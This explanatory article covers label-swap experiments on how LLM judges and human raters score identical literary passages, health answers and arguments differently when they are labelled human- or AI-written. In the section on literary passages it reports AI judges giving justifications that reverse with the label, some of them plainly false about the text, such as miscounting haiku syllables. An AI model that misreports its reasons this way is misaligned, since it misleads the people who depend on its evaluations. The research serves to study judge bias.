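# How authorship and source labels change language model evaluations of the same text

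## What a label swap is and what it can show

A label swap is an experiment that tests how a grader reacts to the stated author or source of a text. The experimenter presents the same essay, answer or research paper several times and changes only the label, for example by attributing it once to a person and once to an AI system. Because the text is identical each time, it cannot explain a difference in grades that is larger than chance would produce. Psychologists first ran such experiments on people. Researchers now run them on large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because these models now do a good deal of the grading that people used to do.

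### What an LLM judge does

An LLM judge is a large language model asked to score, compare or review a text. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave the practice its usual name, "LLM-as-a-judge", and described its basic forms. In single-answer grading, the judge gives a numerical score to one answer to a question. In pairwise comparison, it picks the better of two answers or declares a tie. Either prompt can include a reference solution, which helps with mathematics, and can ask for a short explanation of the verdict. Some judges write whole reviews. In *Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a model acted as a journal referee and gave a quality score from 1 to 100, free-text comments and a recommendation on whether to reject.

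The choice of form depends on the use. Developers rely on pairwise verdicts to rank models and to train new ones on AI feedback, the two uses that *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) highlights. Single scores matter where the number itself has consequences. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) lists grading against a rubric, feedback to students and reward modelling, which uses scores to train another model. Scientific peer review is a newer case. Howell and colleagues cite an estimate that LLMs had substantially modified up to about 17% of the sentences in reviews at top computer-science conferences. They also cite a trial at one of these conferences, ICLR 2025, in which 27% of reviewers updated their reviews after feedback from an LLM.

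Low cost and a respectable record of agreement with people explain much of this. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 matched human preferences between chatbot answers more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans matched one another. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) paid between 31 cents and about seven dollars per thousand pairwise judgements from five 2026 LLMs. At that price nobody reads most of the verdicts, so a grader can react to the author line for a long time before anyone notices.

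### The label effect and the blind score

Write *S(x, A)* for the mean score that a judge gives text *x* when the prompt attributes it to source A, taken over repeated runs. The label effect for that text is

*L(x) = S(x, A) − S(x, B)*

and the label effect of an experiment is the average of *L(x)* over all its texts. With pairwise verdicts the same idea applies to rates: how often an answer wins when it carries label A, minus how often it wins when it carries label B.

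The label effect doesn't show whether a judge penalises one label or rewards the other. Suppose a judge scores an essay on coastal erosion out of 10, and the essay averages 7.4 when labelled as human work and 6.2 when labelled as AI work. The label effect is 1.2 points, but the judge may be marking down text labelled as AI work or marking up text labelled as human work. To find out, the experimenter needs a blind condition, in which the prompt states no source. If the blind score is 7.2, the human label adds 0.2 and the AI label subtracts 1.0, so the effect is nearly all penalty. If the blind score is 6.3, the human label adds 1.1 and the AI label subtracts 0.1, so the effect is nearly all boost. More data from the two labelled conditions would not distinguish these cases.

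The blind score could also fall outside the range, at 7.8 for instance, with both labels lowering the essay's score. That would suggest an effect of the extra line in the prompt rather than its meaning. A placebo label controls for this. *Label Effects* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used one that read "[TAG]" where the others named a human or an AI. A test by Lukassen and colleagues shows why such a control is useful. They studied typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. Notes giving the supposed identity of an answer's author, such as "refugee" or "female", changed about 3 verdicts in 100 beyond chance in the typical model, while a note reading "software engineer" changed about 4. Without the "software engineer" note, the first figure might have been mistaken for a small prejudice.

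Leaving out the author line also does not guarantee that a judge is blind. Howell and colleagues removed the authors' names from ten recent papers and found that GPT-4o-mini could still name who had written six of them, because earlier versions and press coverage had entered its training data. They altered titles and abstracts until the model could no longer do so. A blind score is only a baseline for how the judge rates a text without a label, and it may be wrong for reasons unrelated to labels.

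The method goes back to *Are Women Prejudiced Against Women?* (1968), in which the psychologist Philip Goldberg gave 40 college women booklets of six professional articles. Each article bore the name John T. McKay in half the booklets and Joan T. McKay in the other half, and the instructions never mentioned the authors' sex. The women answered nine rating questions about each article, which gave 54 comparisons. The male name received the better rating in 44, the female name in seven, and three were ties, but the difference was statistically significant only for the articles on law, linguistics and city planning. Goldberg had no unsigned version, so the ratings cannot show whether the male name raised them or the female name lowered them. The result has also not held up well. *Joan McKay Versus John McKay* (1989) pooled the studies built on Goldberg's design and found a negligible average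 difference between ratings of men and women. Résumé audits apply the same method to hiring. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés. Those with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with African-American-sounding names, and because the names were assigned at random, only the names could account for the gap. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 companies and found a smaller racial gap of 2.1 percentage points, or 9% of the contact rate for Black names.

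### Crossing the real source with the stated source

Goldberg's articles all came from the professional literature, and it did not matter who had really written them. Real authorship matters with AI text because human and machine prose differ in ways a judge may detect without any label, and a judge may favour its own output in particular (self-preference). An experimenter who shows human answers labelled human and AI answers labelled AI therefore changes both the text's real source and its label.

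The remedy is a two-by-two design. Half the texts really come from people and half from a model, and each text appears under both labels. That yields two true-label conditions, where the stated source matches the real one, and two false-label conditions, where it contradicts it. Sun and colleagues built such a design from 150 health questions, each with an answer by a human professional and another by GPT-4o. They ran it on LLM judges and also on 40 people without medical training, who rated their trust in 12 answers each on a five-point scale. No participant saw the same answer under both labels. These are the human ratings:

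| Real source of the answer | Labelled human | Labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human professional | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| GPT-4o | 3.92 | 3.78 |

Within each row, the text stays the same and the label changes. The human label adds 0.11 points to the professionals' answers and 0.14 to GPT-4o's. Within each column, the label stays the same and the text changes. GPT-4o's answers score 0.25 points higher under the human label and 0.22 higher under the AI label. So participants trusted the human label more, but they also trusted GPT-4o's text more. An experiment with only true labels would have compared 3.67 for the professionals' answers with 3.78 for GPT-4o's. A reader who saw that 0.11-point lead would wrongly conclude that an AI label does no harm, or even helps, because the better-rated text more than made up for the label's negative effect.

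The design also shows whether the label has the same effect on both kinds of text. Here the effects are nearly equal, at 0.11 and 0.14. If the label had mattered only for machine text, only that row would have shown a gap, and a single average would have been wrong for both kinds of text.

Only the label can explain a difference along a row, because the words are identical. A difference down a column could come from anything that distinguishes one batch of answers from the other, including tone, thoroughness and quality. Sun and colleagues constrained the length and format of GPT-4o's answers and had domain experts check that the two sets were comparable, which rules out some of these differences but not all. A label effect from this design therefore deserves more confidence than a source effect from the same table.

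### Order and repetition

Pairwise comparison is also subject to position bias, a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each of a set of questions twice, which produced pairs of very similar answers, and then showed each pair to three judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts in 65% of cases and Claude-v1 in 24%. Claude-v1 mostly chose the first answer, but much of that preference disappeared when the experimenters renamed the two assistants. Part of it had been a preference for the name "Assistant A", so even a single letter could act as a label.

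A judge's bias towards one position could spoil a label swap. If a judge picks the first answer 60% of the time regardless of content, and the human label is always on the first answer, the human label wins 60% of the time. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) guarded against this by keeping two answers in place and exchanging their labels. Any steady preference for the first position then affects both conditions equally, so subtracting one result from the other removes it. This works less well with a judge that almost always picks the first position, because the labels have little room to change its choice. The full precaution takes four prompts per pair, covering both orders of the answers with both assignments of the labels.

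Judging answers in both orders may hardly be necessary for ordinary material now, but order still affects verdicts on close calls. Lukassen and colleagues found that exchanging the answers changed at most 6 verdicts in 100 beyond chance for the five LLM judges of 2026, compared with 37 and 21 for two judges of the 2024 generation. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) tested closer calls, using pairs of experiment proposals in which one had a planted flaw that typically changed 2% of the text. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the sound proposal in about 66% of presentations, but it did so in both orders for only 43% of pairs. Even for the strongest models, the second measure was eight or nine points lower than the first. The bias also can't be measured once and subtracted from later results, because its direction depends on the layout of the prompt. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases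 in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared summaries of equal length and found that judges mostly favoured the one next to the article, whether it came first or second, and that up to 53% of forced choices flipped when the order changed.

Pairs that flip tend to be those that give the judge little basis for choosing between the answers. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), the judges' verdicts agreed with the reference answer on 60–69% of stable pairs but only 47–51% of pairs that flipped, which is about chance. Labels probably also have the most effect on pairs like these, so a label effect measured on evenly matched answers may overstate the effect on a pair in which one answer is clearly better.

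Scoring each answer in its own prompt, as *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) did with an AI dental coach's answers, keeps the order of the answers from affecting the scores. The scores can still vary by chance, because an LLM normally picks each next word at random from a set of weighted candidates. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Experimenters often set it to zero, as Sun and colleagues and Marioriyad and colleagues did, so that the model picks the most likely word every time. That helps, but Zarei and colleagues still saw two reasoning judges' verdicts change between identical calls at temperature zero, and some of the 2026 models that Lukassen and colleagues tested have no temperature setting.

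Sending every unaltered prompt twice shows how often a judge model changes its verdict without any cue. On a mixed set of user questions, GPT-6.1 Sol repeated 98% of its verdicts and Claude Haiku 5.5 repeated only 91%. The bias is measured as the share of verdicts that change with the cue minus the share that change when the same prompt is repeated. This difference is called the excess. If a new label changed 12% of Claude Haiku's verdicts, about 9 points of that would be the model's ordinary variation, and the other 3 would be attributed to the label.

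Label swaps are also easier to repeat with models than with people. A researcher can't send an employer the same résumé fifty times under fifty names, but a model called afresh has no memory of the previous call. Howell and colleagues could therefore run every combination of author name, university and paper through each of their prompts 50 times, collecting 402,500 responses on ten papers. That many runs show very precisely how one model treats those ten papers, but provide much less evidence about how it would treat others.

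### Two senses of "unstated"

Researchers often describe the influence of a label as hidden or unstated, which can mean two things. It can mean that the label is not among the grading criteria. Marioriyad and colleagues, for example, asked the judge which of two responses was better overall, "considering correctness and clarity". The prompt gave the supposed source of each response a line further down, but included no instruction to use it. "Unstated" can also mean that the judge doesn't mention the label when it explains its choice. Either can happen without the other. A judge that justifies its choice by pointing to the expert who wrote the answer has used a criterion nobody gave it, but has disclosed doing so. A judge told to weigh the credibility of the source might do that and then explain its verdict entirely in terms of style.

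The first sense bears on whether a label effect is an error. Someone grading an answer about drug interactions that they cannot check can reasonably give some weight to being told that a pharmacist wrote it. In a label swap, the label is uninformative because the experimenter attaches it regardless of who wrote the text, but the prompt does not reveal this. When the task is to rate trust, as it was for Sun and colleagues, the source arguably should affect the rating. That defence is much weaker for clarity, which depends only on the text. It also fails in practice when the person reading the grade knows who the author is, because they may then add the author's reputation to a score that already includes it.

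The second sense affects whether anyone would notice the label's influence. A school or journal that checks its judge by reading the explanations will catch only the influences they include, which is why some experimenters also count the share of explanations that mention the label. The order of the response matters too. Marioriyad and colleagues' template put the choice before the reason, and since an LLM writes from left to right, the judge had already given its answer before it wrote any justification. Lukassen and colleagues had their LLM judges explain first and give the verdict last, so the explanation could shape the choice, though it might still omit other influences on it.

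## Literary passages labelled human-written or AI-generated

Literary style gives a judge less to check than the accuracy of a health answer does, so a label can sway the verdict more. In *Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI*, Haverals and Martin (2025) swapped the authorship labels on literary passages and had both people and language models judge them. They posted the paper in October 2025 and added a large analysis of the judges' explanations in a September 2026 revision. They conclude that models have absorbed a human prejudice against AI writing and apply it about 2.5 times as strongly as people do. The evidence that labels sway these judges is strong, but the evidence for the 2.5 figure and for the origin of the bias is much weaker.

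### One bus ride in thirty styles

Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947) tells one trivial story in 99 styles. A man with a long neck quarrels with another passenger on a Paris bus, and two hours later a friend advises him to add a button to his overcoat. Haverals and Martin took 30 of the versions in Barbara Wright's English translation, including a sonnet, a haiku, a Cockney monologue and a lipogram that avoids the letter "e". For each style, they gave GPT-4 the plainest version of the story and a one-line instruction, for example to rewrite it as science fiction. They kept every output, removing only stray remarks like "Here is the rewritten version".

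Each judge saw the name and a short description of a style, the plain story and the two rewrites, and chose the rewrite that better captured the style. In the blind condition, the rewrites were labelled "Version A" and "Version B". In the true-label condition, one was labelled "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)" and the other "AI-generated, written by GPT-4". The false-label condition swapped these two labels. Each of the 556 people judged five pairs in only one condition. Thirteen models from eight companies judged every pair three times in each condition. The table gives the percentage of choices that went to the AI passage.

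| Judges | Blind | True labels | False labels | Fall from blind | Rise from blind | Total shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 556 people | 55.3 | 47.8 | 61.5 | 7.5 | 6.2 | 13.7 |
| 13 models | 49.4 | 29.8 | 64.1 | 19.6 | 14.7 | 34.3 |

Without labels, people slightly preferred GPT-4's versions and the models had no preference. Relative to these rates, a little over half of the total shift is penalty and the rest is boost, for both people and models. This split is harder to interpret than it is with single scores, because the judges always see both labels. When the AI passage loses 19.6 points under true labels, they may be marking it down for "AI-generated" or marking up the other passage for "by Queneau". Labelling only one passage in each pair would separate these effects, but Haverals and Martin did not try that.

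The effect of the labels also varied widely between styles. The models chose GPT-4's Cockney passage 23.1% of the time under true labels and 89.7% under false labels. They never chose GPT-4's version of "Hesitation" blind, and chose it about 10% of the time under either set of labels. Labels generally had more effect when the models had no strong blind preference. In 16 of the 30 styles, neither passage received more than 75% of the blind choices, and the average shift between true and false labels was 47 percentage points. In the other 14, where one passage was a clear favourite, the average shift was about 20 points. Limited room for the choices to shift explains part of this difference, but not all of it, since false labels could have raised GPT-4's share in "Hesitation" much further than they did.

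### How much Queneau's name contributes

The original labels are unbalanced. One names a celebrated author and his translator, while the other names a product and uses the word "generated". Haverals and Martin therefore repeated the test on the models with two other pairs of labels, and reran the symmetric pair at temperature zero.

| Labels shown to the models | Blind | True labels | False labels | Total shift |
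|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queneau / GPT-4 (original) | 49.4 | 29.8 | 64.1 | 34.3 |
| "written by a human" / "written by an award-winning AI" | 49.5 | 41.0 | 60.6 | 19.6 |
| "Human-authored" / "AI-authored" | 49.7 | 39.6 | 62.7 | 23.1 |
| The same, at temperature zero | 50.5 | 37.4 | 61.2 | 23.8 |

The paper describes these shifts as comparable in size to the first, but they are 31% to 43% smaller. Most of the difference arises under true labels. With the symmetric pair of labels, the AI passage falls 10.1 points below its blind rate instead of 19.6, while its rise under false labels hardly changes. Queneau's name apparently helped most when it labelled his own text. Even so, the two words alone change about 23 choices in 100, and giving the AI an imaginary award does not cancel the effect.

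A second study tested whether the result depended on GPT-4's prose. GPT-4 and the original thirteen models each wrote a passage in all 30 styles, then each judged all 420 passages against Queneau's. Across 17,596 verdicts, they chose the AI passage 54.5% of the time without labels, 39.9% with true labels and 65.7% with false ones. True labels therefore lowered the rate by 14.6 percentage points and false labels raised it by 11.2, a total shift of 25.8 points. The shift ranged from −6.7 to 70 points across judge-writer pairs. Cohere's Command R had the largest average shift of any judge, at 54.8 points, but excluding it lowers the overall shift only to 23.6.

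The second study varied the AI writing but not the human writing, so all 420 AI passages were compared with the same 30 by Queneau. The training data of large models very probably includes this book or discussions of it. The models' instructions also named Queneau as the author of the plain story in every condition, including the blind one. Haverals and Martin checked whether familiarity with the book mattered for people, but not for models. About 69% of the people had never heard of the book, and the shift among them was 13.4 points, practically the same as for everyone. Recognition would more likely weaken a label effect than produce one, since a model that recognizes a passage as Queneau's might disregard a label crediting it to GPT-4.

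*Machines Prefer Humans as Literary Authors* (Rospocher, Salgaro and Rebora, 2026) provides a better test by using three unfamiliar stories, which ChatGPT wrote in Italian in the manner of the children's author Roald Dahl. Four models filled in a questionnaire about each story 100 times under each of three statements of authorship: a human, an AI, or the two together. The test involved no famous original, rival passage or style to match, but the AI label still lowered the ratings. On a seven-point scale, beauty averaged 5.34 with the human label and 4.92 with the AI label, and excitement averaged 3.21 and 2.55. On a five-point scale, support for teaching the story in schools fell from 4.21 to 3.64. Joint authorship scored close to human authorship on most of the aesthetic questions. Answers to yes-or-no questions about violence or body-shaming hardly changed, which fits the finding that labels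 matter less when the answer is in the text.

This second experiment has no blind condition, and its judges were small or old models even at the time. It also uses only three stories, which is very few however often the models rate them. One of its largest gaps was on whether the story could win a literary prize (3.09 against 2.35), but this gap may not reflect bias. Human juries award prizes, so a model could give a lower score because a jury might reject an AI author, even if the model rates the story itself just as highly.

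The labels shifted judgments in the same direction in both experiments, and together the results show that neither fame nor style matching explains the whole effect. Haverals and Martin write of models devaluing creative content, but in the Queneau experiment they asked which passage was more faithful to a style. Those figures therefore don't directly measure judgments of quality, since a passage can match a style and still be dull.

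### Reasons that change sides

The models also had to explain each choice briefly, and they often praised a feature under one label and criticized it under the other. Queneau's science fiction version is full of invented words such as "astrohelicoptering". With true labels, Claude Sonnet 4 chose Queneau's version and cited these words as a sign of genuine world-building, while dismissing GPT-4's shuttles and space stations as "superficial sci-fi elements". With false labels, it chose GPT-4's version for its "realistic details" and called the invented words excessive. Mistral Medium 3 described GPT-4's Cockney as "standard English with occasional slang" under the AI label and "more natural and less forced" under the human label.

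Some of the explanations are plainly false. Under true labels, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Queneau's haiku without mentioning syllables. Under false labels, it chose a haiku by the model Mistral Nemo and said that this one followed the 5-7-5 syllable pattern more closely. Queneau's poem, in Wright's translation, fits the pattern exactly, while Mistral Nemo's has four lines and does not fit it.

The lipogram allows a similar check by counting letters. Wright's version contains no "e" and GPT-4's contains nine. The models chose GPT-4's version in 28.9% of runs under true labels and 63.9% under false ones, and GPT-4o mini's justification was that the text successfully left the letter out. Among people, the share choosing GPT-4's version fell from 38.7% under true labels to 18.2% under false ones. Haverals and Martin interpret this as people holding to the rule while models relaxed it. But the two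 human percentages come from only 31 and 33 people, and with samples that small, the shift for a single style can easily move by a dozen points through chance. Also, 46.7% of people chose the rule-breaking version when it had no label, so many of them were evidently not checking the rule.

To measure how common such reversals are, Haverals and Martin paired each judge's explanations from the second study for the same two passages under true and false labels, which gave 5,846 pairs. Two researchers coded 98 of them for six kinds of argument, and three newer models then coded the whole set with the labels hidden. The judge's choice changed in 32.5% of pairs. Combined with the net shift of 25.8 points, this implies that about 29% of pairs moved towards the human label and about 3% moved away from it, so random variation accounts for little of the change.

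When both explanations in a pair appealed to vocabulary or spelling, the judges used the argument to favour different passages 31.4% of the time. The rate was 30.1% for formal rules, 28.6% for genre conventions and 25.4% for naturalness of voice, but only 13.1% for originality and 9% for clarity. Queneau's versions are often stranger and harder to follow than the AI ones, and the judges tended to remark on this whichever label his text carried.

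Here too the models chose before they explained, so their reasons followed the choice, and these reversals should not be counted as a second bias. A reversed argument appeared in 96% of the pairs with a changed choice, compared with about 1% of the rest. Someone who reads only one explanation still cannot tell whether a different author line would have reversed its argument. None of the six codes covers authorship, so the analysis does not show how often the judges explicitly mentioned the label.

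### The comparison with people

People mark down creative writing they believe is AI-generated, though usually not by much. Raj, Berg and Seamans, in *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, found a penalty across 16 experiments with 27,491 participants. The average drop was 6.2%, according to the Michigan Ross business school's report on Berg's work. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, had 654 people assess a short story. The AI label lowered their assessments but not the time they spent reading or the amount they would pay to finish the story. Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, found no reliable penalty among 254 readers of two very short stories. On a seven-point scale, the stories averaged 4.72 with a human label, 4.52 with an AI label and 4.37 with no label, but the sample was too small to establish differences of that size.

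There is good evidence of a modest human bias, and the models did shift more than humans in the Queneau experiment. The ratio of 2.5 between the two shifts is less reliable because it comes from asymmetric labels. Haverals and Martin tested symmetric labels only on models, whose shift fell to 23.1 points. If the human shift had stayed at 13.7 points, the ratio would be 1.7, but the human shift might well have fallen too.

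Models and people also differ in attention. A model processes every word of its prompt, whereas 14% of Todasco and Cesare's original participants could not correctly recall what they had been told about the author. If the same share of people had ignored the labels on the Queneau passages, the shift among those who noticed would be about 16 points, so inattention on that scale explains only a little of the gap between people and models. Disagreement among people may matter more. In Todasco and Cesare's experiment, readers with a low opinion of AI were more willing to recommend a story with a human label, but readers who liked AI showed no such preference. Averaging across all these readers gives a smaller bias than the most prejudiced of them have.

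All 13 models in the first study shifted more than the average person. Cohen's *h*, a standard measure of the gap between two proportions, ranged from 0.40 for Llama 4 Maverick to 1.50 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, compared with 0.28 for people. Each person saw only one condition, so nobody knows how many individuals would have shifted as far as a typical model. The models' larger shifts could mean that they are more prejudiced than people or only that they vary less from one another than people do.

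Haverals and Martin's judge models are also old. They ran the experiments between April and June 2025, and their 2026 revision used newer models only to code the explanations. Lukassen and colleagues found much less position bias in the 2026 judges they tested than in the 2024 ones, and label effects may have changed too. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026), which uses newer judges, predicts lower scores for AI labels than for human names, but it also describes label effects that varied in direction by judge and document.

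### Whether models absorbed the prejudice

Haverals and Martin propose two causes. In the text that models learn from, mentions of AI writing often come with criticism, so the words "AI-generated" make critical language more likely to follow. Training on human ratings then teaches models to treat human judgement as the standard and, by extension, to defer to human work.

The account fits the main facts. The models' bias runs in the same direction as people's, appears in models from eight companies, and persists when the wording changes. The shifts for people and for models also correlate at about 0.4 across the 30 styles, which adds a little support, but this could equally arise because any judge is easier to sway when the passages are evenly matched.

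Haverals and Martin did not examine any training data or alter any model's training, so they have no direct evidence that the models absorbed a prejudice from the text they were trained on. A prejudice absorbed from much the same public text also does not explain why some models shift several times as far as others. At least two other mechanisms would produce a similar shift. A judge might have learned that GPT-4 handles dialect and letter games badly, and use the label as evidence of quality. Or it might infer that authorship is supposed to count because the prompt states it above each passage. The experiment did not include a pair of labels with no bearing on quality, which would have tested the second possibility.

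Models often favour AI stories when nobody labels them, so whatever the mechanism, it responds to the label more than to any quality of machine prose. Running the same label swap on one model before and after it is trained on human ratings would help to separate the two parts of the account. If the prejudice comes from the training text, the model should already show it before that stage, but if it comes from deference to people, it should appear or grow sharply once that stage begins.

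## Health answers and flawed arguments labelled human or AI

Two experiments tested labels on texts with more to check than literary passages. In a health experiment presented at the computational linguistics conference ACL in July 2026, Sun and colleagues found that people and models both trusted the same answer more when it carried a human label. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) had people and models rate the reasoning in news comments, and concluded that source labels mislead people but hardly affect models. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the models in the news experiment also gave lower ratings under the AI label, by about as much as people did in the health experiment.

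### Trust in health answers

In the health experiment, people and models rated 13 statements about each answer from 1 to 5, such as "I trust this information", "The information is objective" and "The structure of the information is clear". The trust score is the average of these ratings. Sun and colleagues report only that average, so their results don't show whether the label changed only the ratings of credibility, which a source may reasonably affect, or also the ratings of clarity and readability.

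The eight judges were GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and four models with downloadable weights. Their prompt gave the question, then a line naming the source, then the answer, and told them to rate "rigorously and strictly" by the 13 statements. All eight gave higher average scores under the human label, and most of these differences were statistically significant. The paper's text doesn't report how large the differences were, so it is hard to say whether the models reacted more strongly to the label than people did.

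All eight models also scored GPT-4o's answers significantly higher than the professionals', whatever the label. Like the 40 human participants, they preferred AI-written text but gave lower scores to text labelled as AI-written. A bias in GPT-4o towards its own text can't fully explain this preference, since models from other companies and the human participants shared it. The AI answers may have been easier to read.

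### The size of the human effect

The paper's April 2026 preprint gives two different sizes for the label effect on people. In its table, the mean trust score is 3.80 under the human label and 3.67 under the AI label (*p* = 0.01, standardised effect 0.23). The text reports *p* < 0.001 and an effect size of 0.39. The text also describes the effect of the answers' real source as smaller than the label effect, but in the table it is larger, at 0.35.

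The table is almost certainly right. A standardised effect is the gap between two means divided by the spread of the ratings. The gap is 0.13 points, or 0.15 in the fitted statistical model, and the spread is about 0.63. That gives an effect between 0.21 and 0.24. An effect of 0.39 would need a gap of about 0.25 points.

The figures in the text of the 2026 preprint seem to come from another experiment. *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports exactly these values from an online survey of 142 people, and the two papers share some authors. The preprint's text also mentions a mixed ANOVA, a test for designs in which some conditions vary between people and others within each person. That fits the survey, where each participant read either professionals' answers or GPT-4's, but not the 40-person laboratory study, where everyone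 read both.

| | Laboratory study, 40 people | Online survey, 142 people |
|---|---|---|
| Human label minus AI label, in points | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| AI-written text minus professionals' text, in points | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Reported effect size of the label | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| Reported effect size of the real source | 0.35 | 0.14 |

Both groups trusted answers more when they were labelled as human, and also when an AI had actually written them. The label had the larger effect in the survey, but the text did in the laboratory. The laboratory result does not fit well with the 2026 paper's statement that people "rely heavily on source labels". The difference in design may explain the reversal, since laboratory participants could compare the two styles of answer while survey participants saw only one.

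The 2025 paper also describes a laboratory study of 40 people with the same design, make of screen and eye tracker as the 2026 one. They may be the same study, so it is safer to count two human experiments here than three. Across these experiments, a human label raised ratings by roughly 0.1 to 0.2 points on a five-point scale. The average in Sun and colleagues' survey combines different reactions to labels. One respondent wrote that an AI label made them read more critically, and another wrote that the label made no difference. Several praised AI answers for their simpler words and clearer structure, which supports the idea that people preferred AI text because it was easier to read.

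### Attention to the label

Sun and colleagues also looked for traces of the label in the models' internal calculations. Companies don't normally provide access to these for their proprietary systems, so the researchers used six open models: two sizes each of Llama and GPT-OSS, and two versions of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3. Only the larger Llama and the larger GPT-OSS were also among the eight judges.

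A language model splits its prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before it writes each new token, it assigns a weight to every earlier one, and these attention weights control how much information it draws from each. The model repeats this in many parallel units, called heads, in each of its layers. Sun and colleagues took the weights from the last layer at the moment when the model was about to write a score, and combined the heads. They then added up the weights on the label and on the answer separately. Since an answer is much longer than a label, they divided each total by the number of tokens:

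*density = total attention on a region / number of tokens in the region*

*LogRatio = log(density of the label / density of the answer)*

Suppose a label of 10 tokens receives 4% of the attention and an answer of 200 tokens receives 40%, with the rest going to the question and instructions. The densities are 0.4% and 0.2% per token, so the ratio is 2 and its natural logarithm is 0.69. A logarithm above zero means the average label token received more attention than the average answer token.

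The LogRatio was above zero for every model and every label. Sun and colleagues call this "label-dominant" attention, which is easy to misread as meaning that the label receives more attention in total than the answer. In the example, the LogRatio is clearly positive even though the answer receives ten times as much total attention as the label.

The label also received more attention per token when it named a human than when it named an AI, and within each model family the gap was wider in larger models. Part of this gap could come from label length, since "Artificial Intelligence-Generated" is longer than "Human Authored". If a model gave both labels the same total attention, the shorter one would still receive more per token.

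Eye tracking showed a similar pattern in people. The 40 participants looked more often at the label when it named a human, and more often at the answer when the label named an AI. Sun and colleagues see a parallel with the models, but they don't assume that the two methods measure the same thing. An eye tracker records where a person looks, while an attention weight is a multiplier in a calculation.

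Since only the label differs between prompts, the experiment shows that changing it changes both the attention weights and the trust scores, but not that the change in attention causes the change in trust. An attention weight measures how much information the model draws from a token, not how that information affects the score, so a model could give a label a lot of attention and still rate the answer the same. The label could also affect the score through the answer's tokens. Because the label comes before the answer in the prompt, earlier layers can mix information about it into the model's representation of the answer, and some of what the last layer draws from the answer's tokens may therefore be about the label.

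To test for a causal link, an experimenter would have to interfere with the model's attention, for example by blocking access to the label's tokens in chosen layers, and check whether the trust gap disappears. Sun and colleagues suggest similar experiments, such as removing or moving the label tokens, but did not run them.

### Entropy and the placebo label

The second internal measurement concerns how firmly a model settles on a score. Before writing a rating, the model computes a raw number, called a logit, for each possible next token. A standard function, the softmax, converts the logits for the scores 1 to 5 into probabilities that add up to one. The entropy of these probabilities is

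*E = −Σ p(y) log p(y)*

where the sum runs over the five scores *y*. Entropy is zero when one score has all the probability, and reaches its maximum of 1.61 (using natural logarithms) when all five scores are equally likely. Here is an invented example for one answer under two labels:

| Label | p(1) | p(2) | p(3) | p(4) | p(5) | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.39 |
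| AI | 0 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.97 |

For the human label, the scores 3 and 5 each contribute −0.05 × log 0.05 = 0.15, and the score 4 contributes −0.90 × log 0.90 = 0.09, for a total of 0.39. For the AI label, the four contributions are 0.15, 0.36, 0.31 and 0.15, for a total of 0.97.

At temperature zero, the judge would output a 4 in both cases, which is its hard rating. Its soft rating, the average of the scores weighted by their probabilities, falls from 4.00 to 3.65. The soft rating can therefore show an effect of the label even when the hard rating stays the same.

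In the models that Sun and colleagues examined, entropy was generally higher under the AI label. They interpret this as greater uncertainty, which is a fair description of the probabilities, but the increase may only be a by-product of the lower scores. If the label moves a judge part of the way from a firm 4 towards 3, the judge's probability is split between the two scores and entropy rises. If the label moved it all the way to a firm 3, entropy would return to 0.39 even though the rating had fallen by a full point. Entropy therefore measures how undecided the score is, not how far the label has moved it.

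The models' trust scores under the placebo label, "[TAG]", were closer to those under the human label than to those under the AI label. Entropy was also similar under the placebo and human labels. This suggests that the models mainly penalised the AI label rather than rewarding the human one.

Attention followed a different order, with the placebo often having the highest LogRatio of the three labels. Sun and colleagues attribute this to extra processing of an unclear cue. If attention to the label raised trust, the placebo should have scored clearly higher than the human label, but their scores were close. This is the paper's best evidence against attention as the cause of the trust gap.

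A single placebo is a weak baseline because a model may react to the placebo itself. "Source of the answer: [TAG]", for example, looks like an unfilled template. Sun and colleagues recommend several placebos matched for length and format. A prompt with no source line would also help. The human participants in the health experiment saw only the two real labels, so their results can't show whether they penalised answers labelled as AI or rewarded those labelled as professional.

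### Fallacies under five labels

Nahar and colleagues did include a condition with no label. They studied fallacies, errors of reasoning that can make a weak argument sound convincing. In one of their examples, a commenter argues that fear of snakes has saved many lives in Nepal, so people should stick to the tradition. This is an appeal to tradition, one of eight kinds of fallacy in the experiment, along with others such as the false dilemma, which presents two options as the only ones, and the hasty generalisation from a few cases.

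The experiment used two comments on each of 48 news articles, one sound and one fallacious. All the comments came from a collection that people had written with AI assistance. Because the real source was always the same, the experiment does not test whether judges prefer human or machine prose.

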